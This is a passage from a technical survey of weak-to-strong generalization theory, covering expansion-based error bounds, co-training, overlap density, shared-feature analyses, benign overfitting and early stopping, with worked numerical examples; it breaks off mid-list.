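For positive reviews, the theorem gives 0.29 + 0.33(1 − 1.5 × 0.497), which is about 0.37. That is above the supervisor's error, so it guarantees no gain, and in the worst run there was none. For negative reviews the same formula gives 0.09. The reported 0.05 comes from a tighter version of the theorem in the paper's appendix:

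err(s, f) ≤ (err(s, g) − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αρ) / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα)

Both versions guarantee a gain on negative reviews, and the student's error did fall from 0.11 to 0.04. For positive reviews, both versions give 0.37.

The bounds in the table leave out the terms in ρ, so they are true upper limits only for a student that is robust everywhere. For negative reviews, the tighter formula's guarantee still holds if the student is robust on roughly three quarters of them or more. For positive reviews, the simpler theorem allows disagreement and non-robustness of about 0.29 in total, and disagreement alone takes up all of that, though the tighter version has a less strict condition.

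The student's results are slightly better when averaged over the five runs. It got 95.5% of the covered negative reviews right, compared with 89.5% for the rule, and 69.1% of the covered positive ones, compared with 67.1%. The difference for positive reviews is smaller than the variation between runs. A student that only counted words matched the rule's accuracy exactly on both classes and called every uncovered review negative, for an overall accuracy of 50.1%. When trained on true labels, it reached 84.9%, so it could learn the task.

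The results for uncovered reviews use a version of Theorem 4.2 that allows different amounts of expansion into the two covered sets:

| Uncovered reviews | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion into correctly labelled reviews | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion into wrongly labelled reviews | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Student's actual error (worst run) | 0.16 | 0.29 |

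Both bounds are better than guessing. With the same measurements, the weaker bound, which uses only correctly labelled neighbours, would be about 0.84 for negative reviews and 0.58 for positive ones. The difference shows how much the wrongly labelled neighbours contribute. An earlier bound for rule-based labelling counted every uncovered example as a mistake, so with 6% coverage it would have been at least 94%.

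The bound for uncovered negative reviews, however, is very sensitive to small errors in its inputs, because its formula divides by a number close to 0.03. If the expansion into correctly labelled reviews were 0.15 instead of 0.16, the bound would rise by more than 10 points.

The student's accuracy averaged 81.8% over all the reviews, compared with 89.4% for the same classifier trained on true labels. The student came within 7.6 points even though it trained only on the 6% of reviews that contained a trigger word, many of them mislabelled. The theory explains this result qualitatively, and it correctly separated the class with a clear gain from the class without one, although two classes of one dataset are a small test.

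*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) calculates a bound for a network trained to outline cell nuclei in microscope images of brain tissue. The bound was 0.32, and the student's error was 0.17, again lower than the supervisor's.

### From co-training to weak supervisors

The idea that unlabelled examples can correct a weak classifier is much older than language models. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) studied web pages that have two views: the words on the page and the words in links to it. The words "my advisor" in a link suggest a faculty member's page, as does the phrase "research interests" on the page itself. In co-training, each view has its own classifier, and each classifier labels new pages for the other to learn from.

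Blum and Mitchell proved that co-training can raise even a weak initial classifier to any desired accuracy using only unlabelled examples. They assumed that the task is learnable under random label noise, that each view alone determines the class, and that the two views are independent given the class. Independence makes one classifier's fixed mistakes act as random noise for the other. Among faculty pages, for example, the link-based classifier is equally likely to be wrong whatever words are on the page, and those words are the page-based classifier's only input.

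In Lang and colleagues' terms, two pages are neighbours if they look identical in the student's view. The student cannot tell them apart, so it is robust everywhere, and independence makes c equal to 1 and q equal to 0. Theorem 4.2 and the tighter correction theorem then both reduce to Blum and Mitchell's result, in which the student's error on covered and uncovered examples alike is at most

(err(s, g) − α) / (1 − 2α)

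A student whose disagreement with the supervisor is as low as α makes no mistakes at all.

Independence is a very strong assumption. Blum and Mitchell called it somewhat plausible for web pages, since different people write a page and the links to it, but they also saw their theorem as a reason to doubt it. If the views were independent, the unlabelled pages alone would almost determine the correct classification, and a slight hint would be enough to tell which class is which.

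*Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) replaced independence with a much weaker assumption, called expansion. Each classifier is confident about some examples and unsure about the rest. As *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) formulates it, expansion means that the probability that exactly one classifier is confident is at least a fixed multiple of the probability that both are or the probability that neither is, whichever is smaller. So as long as there are some examples where both are confident and some where neither is, there are also examples that one classifier can label for the other, which is why co-training works in rounds. The proof assumes that neither classifier is ever confident but wrong, so it covers missing labels but not wrong ones. Balcan and colleagues treated noise only heuristically.

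Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, extended expansion to wrong labels. In self-training, a new model learns from the pseudolabels of an earlier one. Two inputs are neighbours if small changes, such as cropping an image, can make them coincide. Wei and colleagues compare each set of examples with its whole neighbourhood within the class, so their expansion factor, written C here, can exceed 1. Their bound is

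student error ≤ (2 × supervisor error + 2Cμ) / (C − 1)

where μ limits the share of inputs whose true class could change under such small changes. If C is 5, the supervisor's error is 20% and μ is 0, the student's error is at most 10%. The theorem requires C to be above 3 and the supervisor to mislabel less than a third of every class. It also applies to a particular training objective, which penalizes the student for disagreeing with the pseudolabels and for changing its answer under small changes to the input. The balance between the two penalties depends on C, so a developer would need to know the expansion before training.

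To show that expansion is realistic, Wei and colleagues looked among the images that the generator BigGAN could produce for correctly classified neighbours of misclassified images. They found close neighbours, but the nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away. Expansion can therefore hold for all possible images even if it fails for any sample of them. Their theory relies on a network generalizing to the images that lie between the sampled ones.

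Lang and colleagues adapted this approach to supervisors that abstain. Applying Wei and colleagues' theorem directly means treating every missing label as a mistake, which requires coverage of at least two thirds. The theorem also depends on expansion from wrongly labelled examples to correctly labelled ones. Lang and colleagues translated the theorem's requirement into their own terms and found that expansion would have to exceed 0.49 for the positive film reviews, but they measured 0.32. Their own theorem needs only some expansion from correctly to wrongly labelled examples, and the bound depends on how much there is.

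### From every neighbour to most neighbours

All these versions of the theory require the student to be adversarially robust on most or all inputs, meaning that no change to the input within its neighbourhood alters the student's answer. Ordinary networks rarely have this property, yet students outperform their supervisors without being trained for it. A theory that requires it would leave most of the observed gains unexplained.

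Lang and colleagues relax the requirement to robustness on average. For each input x, let r be the probability that the student answers a randomly chosen neighbour differently from x. The student is η-robust at x if r is at most η, so η = 0 is the adversarial case. If r averages γ over all inputs, then by Markov's inequality the share of inputs where the student is not η-robust is at most γ/η. A student that changes its answer for 1% of neighbours on average is therefore 0.1-robust on at least 90% of inputs, even if each of those inputs has some neighbour where the answer changes.

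In exchange, the data must have a stronger kind of expansion. A group of correctly labelled reviews could have many mislabelled neighbours, with each review reaching nearly all of them through a few rare paraphrases. A student could then change its answer on just those paraphrases, remain almost perfectly robust on average, and correct very little. Robust expansion rules this out. Each pair of neighbours is joined by a link, weighted by how common the two examples are, and the size of a neighbourhood is the size of the smallest part of it that still accounts for a share 1 − η of the weight. Both theorems hold in the same form when this measure replaces ordinary expansion and η-robustness replaces robustness.

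The measurements on film reviews used ordinary expansion, so they do not show whether real text has robust expansion. The team also did not try to use the theory to improve the student. They suggest looking for a neighbourhood structure and a class of students that expand well, then fitting the pseudolabels while keeping the student as robust as possible. *DC-W2S* (2026) takes a similar approach to training a model that grades the steps of biological reasoning, and proves that enforcing robustness to neighbours does not necessarily make it harder to generalize from a finite sample.

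### Data that contain easy and hard patterns

Expansion describes what the data must be like, but not which examples to collect. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) gives a more concrete account, which distinguishes easy patterns, which both the supervisor and the student can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. In film reviews, the word "horrible" might be an easy pattern, and a remark that half the audience left early might be a hard one.

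A review that contains the word "horrible" and also says the audience left is an overlapping example. The supervisor labels it correctly because of "horrible", and from many such labels the student can learn that an audience leaving signals a negative review. It can then classify reviews that contain only this hard pattern, for which the supervisor's labels are close to useless. Overlap density is the share of overlapping examples in the data. Since the student can learn the hard pattern only from these examples, their number limits its progress more than the size of the whole dataset does.

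Shin and colleagues turn this into a bound by applying Lang and colleagues' argument to two particular sets. They assume expansion, with parameter c, between the correctly labelled overlapping examples and the wrongly labelled examples that have only the hard pattern. Let β be the supervisor's error on hard-only examples and D the student's disagreement with the supervisor there. Let D′ be the student's disagreement on the correctly labelled overlapping examples, and ρ′ the share of them at which it is not robust. Then

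student's error on hard-only examples ≤ D + β − 2cβ(1 − D′ − ρ′)

This repeats the counting argument behind Theorem 4.1. The last bracket is a lower limit on the share of overlapping examples that the student gets right robustly, and c determines how many corrections follow from them. Overlap density does not appear in the formula, but it enters through the assumptions that the overlapping examples have enough hard-only neighbours and that the student has enough overlapping examples to learn from.

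Real examples are not marked as overlapping, so the team devised a way to detect them. The method classes examples as hard-only if the supervisor has low confidence on them. Among the rest, it classes examples as overlapping if their representations are most like those of the hard-only ones. The team then trained students on sets in which detected overlapping examples made up anywhere from 0 to 100% of the data. On 19 language datasets, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised a Llama model with 8 billion. On nine other datasets, the supervisor was a program that combines the outputs of several labelling rules.

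Accuracy generally rose with the share of overlapping examples. Students did worse than their supervisors when there were too few of these examples or when detection was noisy. With a moderate number they did about as well or slightly better, and with many they came close to students trained on true labels. Part of this improvement may come from cleaner labels, which would help a student even if it learned nothing new from the overlap. Replacing non-overlapping examples with overlapping ones removes many of those on which the supervisor was least confident, and so probably many wrong labels.

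A simulation gives clearer evidence. The supervisor could not see the hard features, so it could only guess on hard-only examples. The training data contained 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples, and the team added overlapping examples five at a time. Most of the improvement occurred on hard-only test examples. Since the supervisor's labels for hard-only examples were guesses, the student must have learned the hard pattern from the overlapping ones. With little overlap, the student was worse than its supervisor even on easy-only examples, because it had learned from the guessed labels.

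Shin and colleagues also used their detection method to choose where to collect data. In another simulation, they used five sources with overlap densities between 0.05 and 0.8. Their algorithm balanced trying every source against returning to the most promising one. It increasingly drew from the densest source, and students trained on its data did better than students trained on data from randomly chosen sources. On real language data, the method sometimes beat random sampling, but they do not expect it to help when overlap is scarce or hard to detect.

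### Corrections as labels that the student does not fit

Lang and colleagues summarize their explanation by saying that the supervisor's mistakes are hard to fit "without incurring additional error". In their theory, every correction on a covered example comes from a wrong label that the student does not fit. Over the whole distribution of inputs, this is true by definition, because a student that is right where the supervisor is wrong must disagree with it there.

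Training uses a finite sample, however, and the definition does not determine whether the student fits the wrong labels in that sample. A large network can memorize all of them and still answer correctly on new inputs of the same kind. The theorem may apply to such a network, since err(s, g) is measured over the whole distribution, not the training set. But the network fit the mistakes easily, so difficulty in fitting them cannot explain the gain. Lang and colleagues leave the step from sample to distribution to standard results on generalization. Those results work well for a simple student whose disagreement in training is close to its disagreement on new data, as one would expect of a linear classifier trained on enough examples. They are much less informative about a network that fits every label it has seen.

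Other theories explain the gain by how the student learns rather than by the neighbourhoods of the data. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that, in simple models, a student can outperform its supervisor because of its regularization, the penalty that keeps its weights small. This penalty can make up for too weak a penalty in the supervisor's training, or it can suit the target better. In another of the paper's models, the student learns easy features from the supervisor and already has harder ones from pretraining. None of these results assumes expansion, so a lack of measured expansion does not rule out a gain.

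## Errors that pass through features shared by supervisor and student

Several theories treat each model as a linear function of features fixed in pretraining. They compare the two models' features to calculate which of the supervisor's errors the student can represent, and which of those persist on new inputs. They can therefore explain how the student outperforms its supervisor even when it memorizes the supervisor's wrong pseudolabels.

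In these theories, the supervisor makes systematic errors because its features lack something the target depends on. Its other errors come from its limited sample of noisy labels. Sharing features with the supervisor helps the student avoid the systematic errors, while having different features helps it avoid the errors from the sample.

### What the supervisor's features leave out

Suppose an essay's grade is the sum of two uncorrelated scores, one for grammar and one for argument. The supervisor's features capture only grammar, while the student's capture both. The student would learn the right weight for the argument score from true labels, but the supervisor's labels contain no information about that score. The student therefore gives it no weight and reproduces all of the supervisor's error.

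*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) proves a general version of this. The supervisor and student both train by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The theorem concerns the prediction gap, which is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the same model trained on true labels. If the model trained on true labels is nearly perfect, the gap is almost the same as the student's error. Otherwise, with a small penalty and well-conditioned features, the student's error is roughly the gap plus the error of the model trained on true labels.

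Let y be the list of true labels for the n examples that the supervisor labels. For each model, let K be an n × n table of similarities, whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the features of examples i and j. Then define

P = (K/n)(K/n + cI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and c is the total strength of regularization. P_w is this matrix for the supervisor and P_s is the one for the student.

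P takes any list of labels for the n examples and returns the part that the model can express. Each eigenvector of K/n is a pattern of labels with an eigenvalue λ, and P keeps a share λ/(λ + c) of that pattern. If c is 0.1, P keeps 91% of a pattern with eigenvalue 1 and 9% of a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01. The matrix I − P_w returns the part of the labels that the supervisor cannot express.

The main result, Theorem 3.8, is that with high probability

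prediction gap = ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖²/n ± o(1)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and o(1) is a quantity that vanishes as the number of samples grows. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the true labels, removes the part the supervisor can express, and keeps the part of the remainder that the student can express. In the essay example, I − P_w removes grammar and leaves argument, and P_s keeps all of the argument.

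A student can be poor even when the gap is zero. If the student also lacked any feature for argument, the formula would give zero because true labels would not have helped that student either.

The theorem assumes that each model's features have a principal part and a remainder. The principal part looks much the same in any reasonably large sample, so what a model learns through it carries over to new inputs. The remainder is either very small or spread so evenly over very many directions that no two examples resemble each other in it. The table K uses only the principal part. The remainder affects the formula through c, because it acts like an extra penalty on the weights. This assumption covers models with far more features than training examples and models whose features vary in only a few directions.

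### An error of 0.4 that becomes 0.16

One of Xue and colleagues' examples can be worked out by hand. The target y is a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1. The student has a feature equal to y. The supervisor has a noisy version of it,

q = √a · y + √(1 − a) · z

where z is independent noise with variance 1 and a is the signal strength, here 0.6. Each model also has a very large number of faint features that contain only noise.

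The best linear prediction of y from q is √a · q, so the supervisor outputs about 0.6y + 0.49z. Its error is the difference between y and this output, 0.4y − 0.49z. Because y and z are uncorrelated, the sizes of the two components add:

| Component of the supervisor's error | Squared size | What happens to it in the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4y | 0.16 | inherited |
| −0.49z | 0.24 | fitted in training, absent on new inputs |
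| Total | 0.40 | student's error is 0.16 |

The inherited component arises because the supervisor's feature is noisy. Least squares therefore shrinks the supervisor's predictions towards zero, and the student learns the shrunken relationship. The pseudolabels don't show that the weight on y should be 1 instead of 0.6. This error would do no harm if the task were only to predict whether y is positive, since 0.6y always has the same sign as y.

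The other component is more surprising, because the student uses its faint noise features to fit the pseudolabels almost perfectly, including z. When there are many more of these features than examples, each training example has its own combination of noise values, nearly at right angles to every other example's. By adding a small multiple of one example's noise values to its weights, the student can correct its output on that example and hardly change its output on any other. A new input has a different combination, so the accumulated adjustments barely affect the student's output on it. With n examples and d noise features, the adjustments add about 0.24 × n/d to the error on new inputs, which is 0.000024 for 100 examples and a million features.

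The misfit theorem still applies, provided we measure the misfit on new inputs, where the student and supervisor differ by 0.49z. The misfit there is 0.24, which is also the gain. On the training examples the misfit is close to zero, so anyone judging from the training loss would conclude that the student had copied its supervisor.

### Benign overfitting

Overfitting is benign when a model fits noisy or wrong labels in its training set and still predicts well on new inputs. Xue and colleagues give a general condition for this in weak-to-strong training. The student's remainder features must be rich enough to fit any labels, the same model trained on true labels must be nearly perfect, and the prediction gap must be smaller than the supervisor's error. The student then has almost no training error, and on new inputs it improves on the supervisor by at least the supervisor's error minus the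 prediction gap, up to a vanishing term.

An earlier paper, *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024), proves a more extreme result for classification. The true label is the sign of one hidden feature. The supervisor trains on n true labels and then labels a much larger set of m examples for the student. The student's features include all of the supervisor's, so it could imitate the supervisor exactly. Each model uses the smallest weights that fit all its training labels. As n grows, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%, the same as guessing. The student's accuracy approaches 100% if m grows fast enough, and 50% if it does not.

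On a new input, the student's output is equivalent to λ times the hidden feature plus independent noise of unit variance, which gives it an accuracy of

1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

A supervisor accuracy of 53% corresponds to λ = 0.1, 75% to λ = 1 and 97% to λ = 10. Even at 53%, the supervisor is right slightly more often than it is wrong. If the hidden feature is prominent enough among the student's features, this small advantage adds up over many pseudolabels, while the supervisor's errors remain scattered over very many other features.

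In some settings the theorem covers, a student trained directly on the n true labels would fail. The supervisor turns these few correct labels into many poor ones, and the student learns more from the poor ones. This does not work if the student has exactly the supervisor's features, because the student is then reduced to guessing whenever the supervisor is.

These results hold in a limit, but in Wu and Sahai's simulations with n = 50, the student's accuracy rose gradually with m instead of jumping from 50% to 100%. Wu and Sahai also expect the student to start imitating its supervisor once pseudolabels far outnumber features, as Burns and colleagues predicted for unlimited data. The student in the 0.16 example would not do this, because none of its features is correlated with z. It can fit the supervisor's noise only by memorizing individual examples, which becomes impossible when there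 are too many.

Overfitting can also be harmful. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves conditions for both benign and harmful overfitting when the student is a nonlinear network that learns its own features. For a given mix of examples, overfitting is benign if there are enough pseudolabels and the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the number of dimensions. The training loss becomes as small as desired in both cases, so we cannot tell from a low training loss which one occurred.

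### Noise from the supervisor's training sample

So far the supervisor's errors have come from its features. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a supervisor whose features are good enough for the task but whose n training labels contain random noise of variance σ². Its errors come mostly from the particular sample it was trained on.

The intrinsic dimensions d_w and d_s are the numbers of independent directions in which the supervisor's and the student's features vary. The correlation dimension d_sw measures how much the two feature spaces overlap and is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between them. It is 0 if the spaces are at right angles and equals the smaller of d_w and d_s if one space contains the other.

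Least squares picks up noise of about σ²/n for every weight it fits. In units of σ², the supervisor's error from noise is therefore about d_w/n. If the student then trains on N pseudolabels, its error from the same noise is about

d_sw/n + (d_s/N) × (d_w − d_sw)/n

The student reproduces all of the supervisor's noise in the directions that both models share, and this gives the first term. It cannot express the noise in the supervisor's other directions. That noise acts like random label noise when the student is trained, so averaging over the N pseudolabels leaves only a fraction d_s/N of it.

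For example, let d_w = 100, d_s = 20, d_sw = 10, n = 1,000 and N = 2,000. The supervisor's error is 100/1,000 = 0.1. The student's is 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0109, about a ninth as much. Changing the overlap or the number of pseudolabels gives:

| Overlap, d_sw | Pseudolabels, N | Student's error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.0190 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.0109 |
| 10 | unlimited | 0.0100 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.0208 |

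More pseudolabels cannot bring the error below d_sw/n, which is 0.01 here. To lower this limit, a developer would need a supervisor that shares fewer features with the student, or more true labels to train the supervisor on.

If the student trained directly on the 1,000 true labels instead, its error from noise would be about 20/1,000 = 0.02. Training on the supervisor's labels does better than this when the overlap is 10 but slightly worse when it is 20, even though the student's error is then still only about a fifth of the supervisor's. A developer who has the supervisor's training labels should care about this comparison at least as much as about the gain.

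For Gaussian features, the exact formulas divide by n − d_w − 1 instead of n. This makes the supervisor's error 0.111 and the student's 0.0121, but leaves their ratio unchanged.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the idea with recognizing a car's make. A student might rely on the simple logo, while a supervisor relies on the complicated overall design. Noise in the supervisor's training labels distorts how it classifies designs, but those distortions have little to do with logos, so they average out for the student.

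The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for systematic error. It limits the student's systematic error to the supervisor's plus ρ_s, the smallest error that the student's features allow. This does not rule out a student with more systematic error than the supervisor. The case for a gain therefore assumes that the noise variance is much greater than ρ_s + ρ_w, where ρ_w is the smallest error that the supervisor's features allow.

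Simulations tested cases where that assumption fails, using a supervisor with 200 dimensions and a student with 100. With high noise and an overlap of 10, the student outperformed both its supervisor and the same model trained directly on the n true labels when n was moderate and N was large. As n rose further, direct training overtook the student. With an overlap of 90, the student still outperformed its supervisor but never outperformed direct training. With noise reduced to about the level of the approximation errors, the student sometimes did worse than its supervisor.

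### When the pseudolabelled inputs have a different mix

The averaging in this formula also depends on which inputs the supervisor labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) extends the formula to data with two groups, such as photographs of cows and camels against typical and unusual backgrounds. Both models have features for the animal, as well as features that mix the animal with the background, which differ between the two models.

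Let ℓ be the share of unusual backgrounds in the supervisor's training data and u their share in the pseudolabelled data. The test data contain equal numbers of typical and unusual backgrounds. If the models' background features do not overlap and pseudolabels are unlimited, the errors are, up to a common factor,

supervisor: p + (0.5 − ℓ)²M

student: 1 + (u − ℓ)²M

where p counts how many versions of each animal feature the supervisor has, including those mixed with background, and M measures how far apart the two groups' backgrounds are.

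With p = 2, M = 20 and ℓ = 0.4, the supervisor's error is 2.2 and the student's is 1 if the pseudolabelled photographs have the same mix of backgrounds as the supervisor's training data (u = 0.4). If only a tenth of them have unusual backgrounds (u = 0.1), the student's error rises to 2.8, above the supervisor's, and adding more pseudolabels can't fix this. The supervisor's background-related mistakes cancel out for the student only when the backgrounds occur in about the proportions that the supervisor trained on. In other proportions, these mistakes, which arose by chance in sampling, have a consistent direction, and the student learns them as if they were effects of the animal.

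Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on four image datasets, using pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models. When the supervisor had trained on unbalanced groups, the average gain was positive for equally unbalanced pseudolabelled data and shrank as those data became more balanced. The usual advice to balance a training set held only when the supervisor had trained on balanced groups.

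### Estimating overlap in real networks

Testing these theories on real networks requires comparing the networks' features. This is difficult when one network has 512 features and another has 2,048, because the two sets of features have no common coordinates.

Dong and colleagues tested students on estimating people's ages from photographs. The students used features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and the supervisors were five ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks. Students tended to recover more of the performance gap when the estimated overlap was a smaller share of the supervisor's dimension. But to estimate the overlap, Dong and colleagues mapped one network's feature space into the other's with a random matrix, which does not line up corresponding features. On average, the overlap this produces is d_s × d_w divided by the larger network's number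 of features, whatever the two networks have learned. The trend may therefore reflect the networks' dimensions more than the features they share.

In another part of the experiment, which does not depend on this estimate, the team added random noise to the true labels. PGR rose, as we would expect if much of the student's advantage comes from filtering noise.

Xue and colleagues avoid the problem of coordinates by comparing the networks on examples. P_w and P_s are both n × n matrices for the same n inputs, however many features each network has. The theorem's formula also contains the true labels, but these can be replaced by a worst case:

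prediction gap ≤ C × ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖² + o(1)

C is the average squared label. The norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any list of labels. Computing it requires no labels, only the two networks' features on a set of inputs. In the example with signal strength 0.6, this bound is 0.4, no better than the supervisor's error. A variant that uses ‖P_s(I − P_w)P_s‖ gives exactly 0.16. In the experiments with real networks, however, the two bounds did about equally well.

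Each experiment kept one student and varied the supervisor:

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | What trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | three chemical properties | final layer |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | two sets of moral judgments | final layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | whole model |

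The text experiments involved 52 language models, including the two students. Across all eight datasets, a smaller norm went with a lower student error, and the team describes the rank correlation as strong. The norm also reflected differences that size did not. For example, some molecular supervisors with a width of 64 produced better students than others with a width of 128, probably because they had trained for longer, and the norm reflected this. Among the smaller language models supervising Qwen-7B, the norm still predicted the student's error well, but the number of features predicted it poorly.

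Computing the norm requires choosing four constants, two for the student and two shared by all the supervisors. They determine which features count as principal and how strong the regularization is. Xue and colleagues used the same constants for all three molecular datasets. For Qwen-7B, they tried many combinations on each dataset and reported the best, which requires already knowing the students' errors. Even the worst combination gave a correlation of about 0.6 on those datasets, so tuning does not explain the whole result. For the embedding models, some settings gave lower correlations.

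The norm ranks supervisors by how good a student they produce, not by how large the gain is. A more accurate supervisor will often have both a smaller norm and a better student, so part of the correlation may reflect the supervisor's accuracy. The correlation would still be useful to a developer who has no true labels for measuring accuracy.

### When different features help and when they harm

Under Xue and colleagues' theorem, the best supervisor has features that cover everything the student can express, whereas under Dong and colleagues' formula, its features are as different from the student's as possible. Both results are correct, and they differ because each leaves out the error that the other describes. Xue and colleagues assume samples large enough for the noise in the principal features to be absorbed into the o(1) term, and Dong and colleagues assume that the supervisor's features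 capture almost all of the target.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, put both errors into one bound. With unlimited data and the best supervisor that its features allow, the student's extra error compared with training on true labels is the size of

Π_S(I − Π_T)f

where f is the target and Π_S and Π_T are projections onto the student's and supervisor's features. This is the expression from Theorem 3.8 without regularization. When the supervisor has trained on a finite sample, its noise adds to this. The student copies the noise in full in directions that it has learned and strongly damps it in the others. How many directions it learns depends on how long it trains. Wu and colleagues also prove that the student outperforms its supervisor given enough pseudolabels, but only if both models' features can express everything, so that guarantee covers noise and not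 missing features.

The earlier example, with d_w = 100, d_s = 20, d_sw = 10, n = 1,000 and N = 2,000, shows how the two errors combine when the supervisor's features also miss part of the target. If the missing part has a squared size of 0.05 and the student could represent all of it, the supervisor's error is about 0.15 and the student's is about 0.06. The gain is still about 0.09, nearly all of it from filtered noise. But 0.05 of the student's error will remain however many pseudolabels the student receives and however many true labels the supervisor trains on. Training the student directly on the 1,000 true labels would give an error of about 0.02, so a missing feature can make the supervisor a poor choice even when the gain is large.

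If both models can express the target, their features must have at least the target in common, so d_sw is at least 1. In the car example, if logos and designs each identify the make, they are correlated through it. Liu and colleagues model this overlap by giving both networks the same features for the animal and letting them differ only in how they handle the background.

The ideal supervisor would share with the student only the features that the target depends on. A single measure of overlap cannot identify this supervisor, because two supervisors may both have d_sw = 10 when one shares ten directions that the task needs and the other shares ten that only transmit noise. The label-free norm is also inadequate because it penalizes a supervisor for every pattern that the student can express and the supervisor cannot, including patterns irrelevant to the task, whose absence would reduce the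 noise that the student inherits. Distinguishing these cases requires information about the target, which the two networks' features do not contain.

The analyses above all assume fixed features. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student whose features change during training, and measures how well they align with the target. Even then, its theorem guarantees alignment only to within a minimum error, which depends partly on the supervisor's own approximation and alignment errors.

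## Filtering supervisor error by limiting the student's training

A student that could express all of its supervisor's mistakes may copy only some of them if its training is limited. A developer can limit training by stopping it early, penalizing large weights or providing only a few pseudolabels. Each limit suppresses some patterns in the pseudolabels more than others, and the student improves if the limit suppresses more of the supervisor's error than of the truth.

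### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025) shows that early stopping can produce a gain even when the supervisor and the student differ only in size. Both are random-feature networks, which have two layers but train only the second, leaving the first with fixed random weights. The supervisor has few neurons and trains on unlimited true labels. It finds the best weights for its width, so all its error comes from being too narrow. The student has far more neurons, starts with its trainable weights at zero, and trains on unlimited pseudolabels.

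A very wide student of this kind in effect splits the pseudolabels into separate patterns and learns each at its own speed. By time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of a pattern with speed ψ. Suppose the target is a pattern with speed 1 and the supervisor's mistakes are patterns with speed 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99.3% of the target but only 4.9% of the mistakes. At t = 500, it has learned 99.3% of the mistakes too, and with unlimited training it would copy the supervisor exactly.

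Because the supervisor is narrow, it has few neurons to combine and cannot produce the target without also producing traces of many other patterns. These traces are its mistakes, and most of them are complicated because complicated patterns far outnumber simple ones. The student learns complicated patterns slowly, so stopping its training early filters out mistakes that are more complicated than the target, but not those that are equally simple.

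### Why the supervisor's error squared is a limit

Even perfect timing leaves some error. Scale the target f so that E[f²] = 1, which gives a model that always answers 0 an error of 1. Let L be the supervisor's error. The supervisor g is the best fit its neurons allow, so its mistake f − g is uncorrelated with g, and E[gf] = E[g²] = 1 − L. The pseudolabels are then

g = (1 − L)f + h

where h is uncorrelated with the target and has a squared size of L(1 − L). The supervisor understates the target, which contributes L² to its error, and it adds h, which contributes the remaining L(1 − L).

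A student that stops training at the ideal moment learns all of (1 − L)f and none of h, which leaves an error of L². It cannot recover the missing Lf, because a student that starts from zero can learn each pattern in the pseudolabels only up to its full size. This argument assumes that the student learns every part of the target at the same speed. Medvedev and colleagues prove a general version, in which the student's error is at least three quarters of L².

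If we ignore that constant, a supervisor with an error of 0.1 can at best produce a student with an error of 0.01. An error of 0.5 can fall only to 0.25, and 0.9 only to 0.81. So in this setting, a very weak supervisor cannot produce a very good student, however wide the student is. The earlier example, in which an error of 0.4 became 0.16, also squares the supervisor's error.

The limit does not apply to a student whose trainable layer starts from pretrained weights, because those weights can already contain information about the target that is missing from the pseudolabels. Developers fine-tune language models from pretrained weights, so the limit is weak evidence of how far the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments could have improved.

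### Reaching the limit, and missing it

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette work out when a student's error can be as low as the square of the supervisor's error. Their inputs are points on a sphere in d dimensions, and they sort patterns by degree, with linear functions having degree 1, quadratic functions degree 2, and so on. There are about d^k patterns of degree k, and the student takes about d^(k+1) time to learn them. With d = 100, quadratic patterns take about 100 times as long to learn as linear ones.

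With d-dimensional inputs, a supervisor with d^α neurons can learn patterns of degree below α. If the target has degree k, the supervisor's error is about d^(k − α), and a student that stops training at the right time reduces this to about its square. For a quadratic target in 100 dimensions and a supervisor with a million neurons (α = 3), the errors are about 0.01 and 0.0001. The proof covers formulas that approximate the two errors, which Oliveira and Paquette assume are accurate for the ReLU networks they study. Their simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions closely match the formulas.

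If the student stops training too early, it has not yet learned the target, and its error stays close to 1 however good the supervisor is. Stopping too late does less harm at first. Suppose the target is quadratic and α is 7, so the supervisor's error is about d^(−5). A student that stops after learning patterns up to degree 4 still has an error of about d^(−10), ignoring logarithmic factors. If it continues to degree 6, its error rises to about d^(−7), still well below the supervisor's. Beyond degree 7, it copies the supervisor's remaining mistakes, which lie mostly near the highest degree the supervisor can learn, and it no longer improves on the supervisor.

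Targets that mix several degrees can prevent the quadratic improvement. Oliveira and Paquette give two examples, both with a mostly quadratic target that also has a small part of degree 4:

- With d³ neurons, the supervisor cannot learn the degree-4 part. If that part accounts for a share of about 1/d of the target, the supervisor's error is about 1/d, and no student can reduce it by more than a constant factor.
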